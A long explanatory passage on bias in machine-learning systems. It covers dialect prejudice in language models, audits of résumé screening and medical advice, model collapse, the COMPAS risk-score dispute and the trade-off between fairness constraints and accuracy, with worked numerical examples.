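Human ratings made the models' descriptions of Black people more favourable when the prompt named the group, but not their descriptions of people who spoke African American English. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives most associated with African Americans had an average favourability of 0.2 for GPT-3 and 1.0 for GPT-3.5, which was trained with human ratings. For speakers of the dialect, the averages were −1.1 and −1.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed stronger prejudice against its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know to filter openly racist text out of the training data and to discourage it with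 ratings, but do neither for prejudice about dialect. The web contains plenty of this prejudice, including parodies of how Black people speak.

### Retests on newer models

Models still showed a dialect gap in early 2026. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with yes-or-no questions on 35 pairs of short texts. Each pair had the same content in African American English and standard English. On average, the models called the African American English version professional in tone 77 percentage points less often. Some of that gap may reflect convention, since many workplaces expect standard English. The models' judgements of the writers are harder to defend. They rated writers of the African American English versions intelligent 18 points less often and hireable 31 points less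 often, and all 19 models rated them hireable less often.

When Törnberg kept the language the same and changed only the name, the hiring result reversed. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3 points on average. Other stereotypes remained. For example, 18 of the models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg attributes this pattern to developers training models against the bias that is easiest to check. A developer can compare scores for "Emily" and "Lakisha" in minutes, but few people think to rewrite a whole application in another dialect.

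Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare texts side by side. In Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues' *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), three models rated the content of matched tweets in two dialects for traits such as intelligence and politeness, either one tweet at a time or in pairs. The gaps between the dialects' ratings were generally larger when the models saw the tweets in pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, a standardised measure of the gap rose by 52% on average. An employer's request to rank job applicants is more like the paired test. The researchers retrained one model to give both dialects the same ratings. This reduced the gap for about half the traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but didn't work reliably for pairs.

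Models can differ in how they treat the same dialect. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, asked three models to assign writers to one of two jobs, software engineer or janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of 15 writers of African American English, but for only 8 of 15 when the texts were in standard English. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no gap on this question, though Llama 3.2 called writers of the dialect "stupid" twice as often as writers of standard English. The study used only 15 pairs of texts, so its results are rough at best.

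Models can also fail at their basic task of predicting the next word. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models tended to prefer standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. The dialect's scarcity in training data may contribute to this. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that it makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, partly because quality filters remove it disproportionately.

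### Résumés with different names

Amazon's abandoned tool learned from the company's own applicants, but an employer can now ask a general language model to assess résumés without training it on any. To audit such a model, researchers give it copies of a résumé that differ only in details such as the name, or assign names at random to many résumés.

An early study found strong bias in the expected direction. According to HR Dive, the researcher Kyra Wilson and a colleague had language-model tools rank 550 real résumés under different names, and the tools favoured White-associated names 85% of the time but female-associated names only 11% of the time. The tools compared embeddings of résumés and job descriptions, whereas most later audits asked chatbots for a decision.

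In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The average differences between groups were under half a point. But if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass, and a name could change an applicant's chances by one or two percentage points. The team later tested four more models. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five favoured women and most penalised Black men.

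In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call applicants for a phone screen, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models told not to discriminate showed little bias in simple tests, but large gaps appeared when the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

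Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked for a salary estimate instead. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five models, each playing two kinds of recruiter. The table shows which group each study found the models to favour, and by how much:

| Study and task | By race | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues: GPT-3.5, passing a cut-off of 80 | White men over Black men, by 1.4 points | White women over white men, by 1.4 points |
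| Gao and colleagues: GPT-3.5, phone screen | White applicants, by 2.1 points | Men, by 1.9 points |
| Gao and colleagues: later models, phone screen | From no clear gap to 3.0 points for Black applicants | From no clear gap to 5.8 points for women |
| Karvonen and Marks: interview, realistic details | Black applicants, by up to 12 points | Women, by up to 12 points |
| Keita and colleagues: salary estimate | Varies by model | Men, by 1.0% to 2.8% |

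GPT-3.5 favoured women when it gave scores and men when it answered yes or no, so the direction of bias can depend on the task. Wording also accounts for part of the salary gap. Keita and colleagues described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When they used the same descriptions for both, three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter still gave higher salary estimates for a male name, title and pronouns, but only one of four did so when acting as a senior expert.

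Other studies have found little or no bias. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex in Gao and colleagues' test. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports that the model it tested gave minimal weight to gender and ethnicity. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), recent models had less bias by gender and race than older ones, but bias by educational background remained significant.

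The most likely reason for the reversals is that training meant to remove old biases overcorrected. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, after finding that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Outsiders could test this on models such as Llama 3.1, because Meta has published versions from before and after the later stage of training. Bias in either direction makes predictions less accurate, because a model that favours women because of their names misjudges applicants just as one that favours men does.

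Telling the models not to discriminate did not remove the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of bias. Changing the models' internal calculations worked better, reducing the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below one. The researchers found the patterns of internal numbers that distinguished Black from White and male from female applicants, and shifted them to the midpoint between the groups for every applicant.

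### What a changed answer proves

Audits like these can reveal errors without anyone knowing the right answers. If two applicants have identical qualifications, any standard based on qualifications must accept both or reject both. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, one of its answers is wrong. The number of pairs with different answers is therefore the smallest possible number of errors. Gao and colleagues' counts of differing pairs give these minimums:

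| Model | Pairs answered differently | Minimum share of answers that are wrong | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,396 (5.8%) | 2.9% | 2.1 points, favouring White names |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 3,643 (15.2%) | 7.6% | 3.0 points, favouring Black names |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 547 (2.3%) | 1.1% | 0.7 points, favouring Black names |

The gap understates these errors because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3.5 accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs accounts for the 2.1-point gap, but all 1,396 pairs contain an error. Not all of these errors come from racial bias, since a trivial change to a prompt can reverse a borderline decision. But if that were the only cause, the pairs should split about evenly between those favoring the White applicant and those favoring the Black applicant.

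The same reasoning applies to numerical estimates. If two estimates should be equal but differ by $1,000, their errors add up to at least $1,000. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models Keita and colleagues tested, estimated on average $899 more for the male version when acting as an ordinary recruiter. If both versions deserved the same salary, its estimates were wrong by at least about $450 on average. But both estimates could be right if the model is meant to predict what an employer would actually pay, and employers pay women less for the same work.

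The method has blind spots. It cannot identify which answer is wrong, and a model that rejects two equally good applicants passes the test.

### Medical advice for identical cases

In medicine, the right answer sometimes depends on the patient's group. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders examined answers to pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity. They judged that 91% of the paired answers should have been the same, but most of these differed in content. In the other 9%, a difference could have been appropriate. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* deals with this by including clear-cut cases of anorexia that meet every diagnostic criterion, so the diagnosis should be the same for a man and a woman, even though doctors have historically missed the illness in men.

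The largest audit tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). It presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. They also recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for Black and homeless patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences, so at least some patients would have received the wrong advice, either for too much care or too little.

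In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a later model, GPT-5, with 500 cases. It did no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. The researchers also included a version of each case with no background, as a comparison that can show which descriptions change the advice.

Results also depend on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* audited three Chinese models and found that they showed different amounts of bias on the same task. Qwen's responses suggested that women needed less pain medication.

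A model can exaggerate real differences in disease rates between groups. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, cite a study in which GPT-4 made the patient Black in 97% of the sarcoidosis cases it wrote. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, but they make up far less than 97% of patients. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compared 36,000 invented cases of 18 conditions with US health statistics. OpenAI's o3-mini misrepresented at least one racial group by more than 20% for 14 conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 16. Both models typically included too many Black patients. A student or another model that learns from such invented cases could later misjudge real patients.

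### Learning from text that models wrote

Models are increasingly trained on other models' output, which sometimes includes labels. Törnberg warns that researchers now use language models to label texts as toxic or professional, and that 18 of the 19 models tested labelled messages in African American English as toxic more often than the same messages in standard English. Such labels introduce label bias into any system trained on them. Comparing a small sample of the labels with human judgements would probably not reveal the problem.

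Models also write text that other models learn from, which can make rare patterns disappear. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 documents, ten of them in a minority dialect. It then writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1% chance of being in the dialect, and the next model learns only from those. By chance, six or 14 of them might be in the dialect, and the next model treats that share as the true rate. The dialect has about an 18% chance of having vanished after ten rounds, and about 40% after twenty. Once it is gone, later models can't relearn it because it no longer appears in their training text. A dialect that started with half the documents would almost certainly survive those twenty rounds.

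The decline is faster if each model favours common patterns. If each model produces a dialect at only 80% of the previous model's rate, the dialect's share falls from 1% to about 0.1% in ten rounds. Models' tendency to continue African American English in standard English would have this kind of effect.

Researchers call the general loss of quality "model collapse". *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it typically appears within a few generations when training includes too little fresh human data. Minority groups may suffer earlier. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text based on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies used to study gender and occupation. Differences between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of collapse appeared, even while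 the models became better at predicting text. The effect was strongest when models trained repeatedly on their own output.

A single round can also harm a small group. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues point out in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) that a generator has fewer examples to learn a small group's patterns from. Noise that developers add to protect privacy can also distort some groups' data more than others'.

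Mixing in human text can restore what the loop has lost. Suppose 10% of each round's documents are newly collected human ones, and 1% of those are in the dialect. Even if the dialect had vanished, its average share would rise to 0.1% after one round and about 0.65% after ten, provided the models reproduced it faithfully. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues from a mathematical analysis that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

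Human text helps a group only if it includes that group's writing. The lowest share reported for African American English is 0.007%, and at that rate a million human-written documents would include about 70 in the dialect.

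## Does bias always make predictions less accurate?

The claim that biased records make predictions inaccurate rests on four steps:

1. The recorded outcome departs from the target outcome in a pattern, for example by understating one group's ability.
2. A model fitted to the record learns this pattern.
3. More records of the same kind do not remove it.
4. The model's predictions are therefore wrong about the target outcome.

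Adding more records of the same kind, such as more of the insurer's bills, does not correct the error. Cofone (2025) likewise argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that more arrest data will not correct a model's bias about crime.

A model learns a pattern of bias only if its inputs reveal it, which is why the rubric models in the admissions study showed almost no gender bias.

A distorted score does not always produce a wrong decision. The employer's model gave qualified applicants 0.6 instead of 1.0 but still accepted them. If the records halve everybody's chance of repayment, the scores will be too low but will still rank borrowers correctly. For a perfectly fitted model, the distortion always adds the average of b(X)² to the squared error on the target. But real models fit imperfectly, and their own errors can cancel the distortion. For example, a model with too little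 data on rural borrowers might overestimate their chance of repayment by five percentage points while the records understate it by five. Prejudice can even make a prediction correct, as in the pedestrian search example.

Most of the disagreement, though, is about whether the record departs from the target at all.

### Accurate records of an unjust world

Suppose past discrimination in jobs and housing has left group B with less savings than group A. A lender has 1,000 applicants from each. Whatever their group, 95% of applicants with savings would repay, and 80% of those without. The lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying:

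| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have savings (approved) | 800 | 400 |
| Have no savings (refused) | 200 | 600 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 160 | 480 |
| Default rate if the lender approved everyone | 8% | 14% |

The records contain no errors to correct, and the scores of 0.95 and 0.80 are right for both groups. Yet the lender turns away 60% of group B. Without loans, these people will find it harder to buy a home or start a business, so their children may also apply without savings. Lending based on these accurate scores therefore helps preserve the inequality they reflect.

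The law professor Sandra Mayson (2019) makes a similar case about criminal justice in an article also called *Bias In, Bias Out*. She compares prediction to a mirror because it finds patterns in the past and projects them forward. If police have arrested Black people more often than white people, an accurate forecast of arrests will show the same difference. A judge who relies on experience also projects past patterns forward, but less precisely.

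According to Mayson, a gap between groups in the records can have two explanations. The records may distort what happened. For example, Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it much more often. Or the event may really have been more common in one group. White men commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance. Poverty and segregation can likewise raise the rates of other crimes in some Black communities, without any difference in people's innate tendencies.

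The remedy depends on whether the arrest records are accurate. If they misrepresent crime and nobody can correct them, Mayson thinks they cannot justify coercion. If they are accurate, altering the model only hides a real difference, and the authorities should respond to risk differently, offering support where possible. For example, a court that expects someone to miss a hearing could arrange transport instead of detaining them.

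Cofone replies that a model's accuracy always means its accuracy at predicting the outcome its designer chose, and that arrest is a biased substitute for crime. Mayson largely agrees about arrests. Whether crime itself differs between groups is a harder question. Cofone cites research finding that Black Americans do not commit more violent crime than white Americans after adjusting for factors such as economic conditions and neighbourhood crime rates. But an adjustment like this explains why crime rates differ and does not make them equal. If poverty raises crime and one group is poorer, a correct forecast will still differ between the groups, as the lender's does.

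Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, argues that constitutional doctrine is poorly suited to evaluating the racial effects of criminal justice algorithms. Mayson describes Huq's alternative as a commitment that these algorithms should place no net burden on communities of colour, a test that even a perfectly accurate algorithm could fail.

Even if the outcomes are correct, an unjust past can still make predictions inaccurate through the inputs. Mayson worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time but hardly ever arrested white men. Three past arrests therefore indicated little about a Black man's risk but suggested higher risk for a white man. A model that uses arrest counts but not race would rate the two as equally risky, and so overestimate the Black man's risk relative to the white man's.

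### Targets that depend on judgement

When an employer wants to hire "good employees," there may be no fact about who is a good employee apart from people's opinions, and so no fact for a prediction to get wrong.

Suppose Ana sells 120 units a month and scores 40 out of 100 for helping colleagues, while Ben sells 80 and scores 90. If sales count for 70% and helpfulness for 30%, Ana scores higher overall, by 96 to 83. If the weights are reversed, Ben scores higher, by 87 to 64. The employer could not work out from any data which weights are right. But once it has chosen them, its managers make a mistake if they give a lower rating to someone with exactly the same figures as Ana, and a model trained on their ratings will be inaccurate by the employer's own standard.

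The objection does hold when the user wants to predict the managers' opinion. For example, an applicant who wants to know whether a prejudiced manager will hire them needs a model that reproduces the prejudice.

Many targets are real but hard to observe. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out what a model's user has to assume about them. They distinguish the "construct space", which contains the qualities that a decision should depend on, from the "observed space", which contains the measurements. A college might care about grit, for example, but have only a survey that asks applicants how persistent they are. Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. Since nobody can see that space, the user needs an assumption about it, and they describe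 two:

- **"What you see is what you get":** the measurements match the underlying qualities, with at most a small distortion.
- **"We're all equal":** the groups have almost the same distribution of the underlying qualities, so any large gap in the measurements comes from the measuring.

Suppose applicants from group A average 60 on an admissions test and those from group B average 50. If the test measures both groups accurately, someone from B who scored 55 has an ability of 55. If the groups have the same average ability and the test is accurate for A but understates everyone in B equally, that person's ability is 65. A model that predicts 55 is therefore either right or ten points too low, and the test scores are consistent with both. The person's ability could also be between 55 and 65, because a biased test can exaggerate a real difference between groups.

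A wrong assumption leads to the wrong remedy. Treating people with similar scores alike is fair if the scores are accurate. Giving both groups the same results avoids discrimination if the groups are equal, but otherwise it disadvantages the group that performs better. Friedler and colleagues add that some people adopt "we're all equal" as a moral rule because they think a college should disregard differences that applicants could not control. They can hold this view without thinking the test is inaccurate.

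*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges a related limit on its method for balancing fairness criteria. The method can correct for biased measurement only if the outcomes it treats as true are close to reality.

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) notes in its critique that this framework treats construct spaces as unknowable. Grit may be unknowable, but many other targets, such as illness in the hospital study, can be known at least in part.

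### Small groups and average accuracy

Suppose biased records reduce a model's accuracy from 90% to 60% for a group that makes up 3% of the population, and leave it at 90% for everyone else. Overall accuracy falls only to 89.1%. In a test on 1,000 people, chance can easily move the overall figure by a point or more, so the developer would probably not notice the drop.

For people in the group, however, the risk of a wrong prediction has risen from 10% to 40%. Reporting accuracy by group would reveal this. About 30 of the 1,000 people would belong to the group. If the model is right about only 18 of those 30, its true accuracy for the group is very probably below 80%.

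A smaller loss is harder to confirm. If the model is right about 24 of the 30, its measured accuracy for the group is 80%, but a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 24 or fewer right about 7% of the time. Ferrara warns that fixed limits on the gap between groups often raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara instead proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size and calculates the smallest gap detectable with the available data. Failing to find a gap is not reassuring if there were too few data to detect a serious one.

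### The dispute over COMPAS

Unequal error rates do not necessarily mean that the data are bad. The best-known dispute about them concerns COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), calculates scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from records. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated the tool in 2016, the company would not share its exact calculations.

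Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014, which ran from 1 to 10, and checked whether police had arrested each person for a new offence within two years. It counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

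| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low-risk score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low-risk score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of new arrests | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Higher-risk scores followed by a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

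Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, white people were much more likely than Black people to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups, since police later arrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who had one. Statisticians call this predictive parity. The company also reported that the tool ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica and Northpointe had both calculated correctly, but they disagreed about which numbers should be equal.

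### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' demands conflict. Four quantities describe how a tool performs for a group:

- **p** is the base rate, here the share of the group with a new arrest.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of higher-risk scores that a new arrest follows.
- **FNR** is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk score.
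- **FPR** is the false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk score.

They always satisfy this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

To see why, suppose a tool with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% scores 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%. Of the 500 people with a new arrest, the tool misses 40% and gives the other 300 a higher-risk score. Because the PPV is 60%, those 300 are 60% of all the people with higher-risk scores, so the total is 500. The other 200 had no new arrest. They are 200 of the 500 people without one, so the false positive rate is 40%.

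Now take a group with a base rate of 40% and keep the PPV and FNR the same. The tool gives a higher-risk score to 240 of the 400 people with a new arrest, and to 160 of the other 600. The false positive rate is 27%. In the equation, the two cases are:

0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.27

The group with more arrests has more correct higher-risk scores and proportionally more wrong ones. It also has fewer people with no new arrest, so the wrong scores affect a larger share of them. The tool could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40% by giving higher-risk scores to 90% of the people in that group who are arrested again, but then the false negative rates would differ. When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can give both groups the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and the same share of higher-risk scores that are correct.

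The equation also breaks the COMPAS gap into three factors. The difference in base rates would by itself make Black defendants' false positive rate 1.63 times as high as white defendants'. The tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, and its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants multiplies it by 0.85. The product is 1.91, the ratio ProPublica found. Such a gap can therefore appear even when every record is correct.

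Chouldechova calculated that if the gap were closed by giving both groups the white defendants' false positive rate and PPV, the tool would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, instead of 28%.

ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but it hardly affects the argument. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the dataset had inflated the overall share of people with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. This changed the PPV but made little difference to the two error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

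*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, partly because the rates depend on whom the police arrest. If police had arrested another 500 white people who all had low-risk scores and were not arrested again, the false positive rate for white defendants would have dropped from 23.5% to 17.6%, even though the tool treated the original defendants the same way.

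The gap still matters to the people affected. If the county had detained everyone with a higher-risk score, it would have locked up 45% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again and 23% of the white ones. Criminal history did not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

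### If rearrest is a biased record

Both sides of the dispute used new arrests to measure new crimes. Chouldechova points out that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, according to the latest national figures at the time. Many defendants with no new arrest may therefore have committed another crime.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how this could change the results. In one scenario, white defendants reoffend as often as Black defendants, but the police miss more of their crimes. For simplicity, the researchers treat the records of Black defendants as correct. Applied to ProPublica's counts, the scenario means that about 296 white defendants reoffended without a new arrest. The true figures for white defendants then depend on what scores those 296 people had:

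| Scores of the 296 people | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-risk | 29.3% | 60.0% | 59.1% |
| Like white defendants with no new arrest | 23.5% | 54.5% | 67.2% |
| Like white defendants with a new arrest | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77.3% |
| All higher-risk | 4.4% | 36.5% | 93.8% |
| *Black defendants, for comparison* | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |

In every case, white defendants have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants. Different base rates can't explain this, because the scenario makes them equal. In the last three cases, the tool also fails the test that Northpointe preferred, because a higher-risk score means a greater chance of reoffending for a white defendant than for a Black one. So a tool that looks fair when judged by arrests can be unfair when judged by crimes.

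But the scenario is an assumption. The evidence for it varies by crime and is strongest for drugs. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found a different pattern for violent crime, using data on about 3.5 million incidents known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. This was mainly because arrest rates were lower in places with a larger share of Black offenders. Police may put fewer resources into less serious cases with Black victims, or residents with good reason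 to distrust the police may cooperate less.

If this pattern is typical, arrests for robbery and assault understate offending by Black people relative to White people, and correcting the arrest data would widen the difference in base rates. The study could not cover unreported crimes, and its estimates of the effect of race changed direction depending on which crimes it included. It also cites research on crimes that Black and White people committed together, which found that police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offender.

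Cofone says there is abundant evidence of racial bias in arrests, including a study by D'Alessio and Stolzenberg. But according to Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, that study found that robberies and assaults were more likely to lead to an arrest when the offender was White. COMPAS predicts new offences ranging from misdemeanours to serious felonies, so the bias in its outcome depends on the mix of crimes and on local policing.

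### When the argument holds

Biased records make a model's scores less accurate about the target outcome under these conditions:

- There is a target outcome, or at least an agreed standard, against which the records can be wrong.
- The records depart from it in a pattern. Records that correctly show the results of past injustice do not.
- The model's inputs allow it to reproduce the pattern.
- No other error happens to cancel the distortion.

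Yes-or-no predictions become less accurate only if the distortion also moves enough people to the wrong side of the cut-off. The hospital software meets the conditions, which researchers could show because they had evidence of illness that did not depend on cost. The lender with poorer applicants does not, because its records are correct. Nobody can tell how large the error in COMPAS is, or which group it favours, without a measure of offending that does not depend on arrests.

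## Does making a model fairer cost accuracy?

A fairness constraint is a rule that a developer imposes in training to make some quantity equal across groups. Demographic parity requires a model to accept the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to accept the same share of each group's qualified members.

Fairness constraints can raise or lower how accurately a model predicts its real target. Many researchers have held that they always reduce accuracy, and this is correct for accuracy measured against the recorded data. Ordinary training looks for the formula that best fits that data, out of all those the model can use. A constraint excludes some formulas, and the best one left cannot be more accurate on the data than the best of the full set.

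### The cost when the records are right

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, and has 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 40 |

The lender makes the fewest expected mistakes by accepting only the people with a 0.90 chance of repaying. It then accepts 60% of A and 40% of B and can expect 35 mistakes, an error rate of 17.5%. The lender can achieve demographic parity with the fewest extra mistakes by also accepting the 20 people in B with a 0.45 chance. Nine of them would be expected to repay and 11 to default, so the expected number of mistakes rises by two and the error rate rises to 18.5%. Rejecting 20 applicants from A with a 0.90 chance instead would add 16 expected mistakes.

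*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate this minimum loss of accuracy for real data. The method needs only each person's group and "soft label", meaning the probability of a positive outcome. The most accurate rule that meets the fairness constraint gives each group its own cut-off, and a number λ sets how far apart the cut-offs are. For demographic parity between two groups of equal size, they are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. In the lending example, a λ of 0.05 is enough. The method narrows the range of λ until the gap between the groups is as small as the user wants, then calculates the error rate.

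Developers can use this minimum as a benchmark. If a fair model makes many more mistakes than the minimum, the excess is due to the model rather than the fairness constraint. On artificial data, labelled photographs and income records, the estimated minimum was below the error rates of three existing methods at the same level of fairness. A fourth method often gave an even lower figure, but it calculates a different bound that real models may be unable to reach.

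The guarantees assume exact probabilities, and Sharma and colleagues leave noisy ones to future work. Biased probabilities are a bigger problem. If the records understate how likely the 20 people in the middle row are to repay, and their true chance is 0.60, accepting them reduces the expected number of mistakes from 38 to 34, so the estimated loss of accuracy from fairness would be a gain.

### How a constraint can recover the best model

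Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when this happens without anyone measuring the bias. They consider data in which some qualified members of a disadvantaged group, B, are either missing or listed as unqualified. The records of the other group, A, are correct.

Take an employer with 3,000 applicants from A and 1,000 from B. In each group, the best possible rule accepts half the applicants, and it is right about 80% of those it accepts and 80% of those it rejects. Now let the records list 60% of B's qualified members as unqualified:

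| Applicants from B | Really qualified | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 whom the best rule accepts | 400 | 160 | 340 |
| 500 whom the best rule rejects | 100 | 40 | 460 |

Most people in both rows now look unqualified, so ordinary training rejects all of B. Missing records can have the same effect. If the data included only a fifth of B's qualified members and every label were correct, the top row would contain 80 qualified people and 100 unqualified ones.

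This happens because even the best rule accepts some unqualified people. Once enough records of qualified people are missing, the unqualified people in the top row outnumber the qualified ones. If the best rule made no mistakes, missing records alone would not cause this, because everyone left in the top row would be qualified.

Equal opportunity prevents this outcome. The best rule accepts 80% of A's qualified members. In B it accepts 160 of the 200 people recorded as qualified, which is also 80%, because the mislabelling affected qualified people in both rows equally. The best rule therefore meets the constraint even on the biased records. A model that rejects all of B does not, unless it also rejects all of A, which would mean many more mistakes:

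| Rule | Equal opportunity on the record | Accuracy on the record | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | No | 80% | 72.5% |
| Best rule for both groups | Yes | 75.5% | 80% |
| Reject everyone | Yes | 57.5% | 50% |

Ordinary training produces the rule in the top row, and constrained training produces the one below it. The constraint lowers accuracy on the record by 4.5 percentage points and raises accuracy on the target by 7.5.

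Other constraints are less reliable. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which excludes the best rule in this example. According to the recorded labels, that rule wrongly accepts 20% of A's unqualified members and 42.5% of B's, but most of these B members are qualified people who were mislabelled. Demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, fails when qualified people are missing from the data. In the version with missing records, the best rule accepts 50% of A but only 30% of the people left in B.

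Reweighting is a simpler remedy, in which the developer counts each recorded success in B more heavily until successes make up the same share of both groups. In the mislabelling example, a weight of four is enough to recover the best rule. Reweighting can fail if the records both mislabel some people and leave others out. Suppose a quarter of B is qualified, the records mislabel half of those people, and two-thirds of the unqualified people are missing. A quarter of the remaining records are then successes, which matches the true share, so reweighting changes nothing.

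### What the proof assumes

Blum and Stangl's result depends on several assumptions:

- The groups have equal base rates, and the best rule is equally accurate in both.
- That rule's mistakes fall at random, at the same rate among the people it accepts and those it rejects.
- Qualified people in B are equally likely to be missing or mislabelled, whatever their inputs.
- A is large enough, and the best rule accurate enough, to make rejecting everyone a bad option.
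- There are plenty of data, and the model can use or infer each person's group.

Equal base rates matter most. If the best rule were still right 80% of the time but accepted half of group A and only 20% of group B, it would accept 80% of A's qualified members and 50% of B's. Equal opportunity requires those last two rates to match, so it would exclude the best rule even if the records were perfect.

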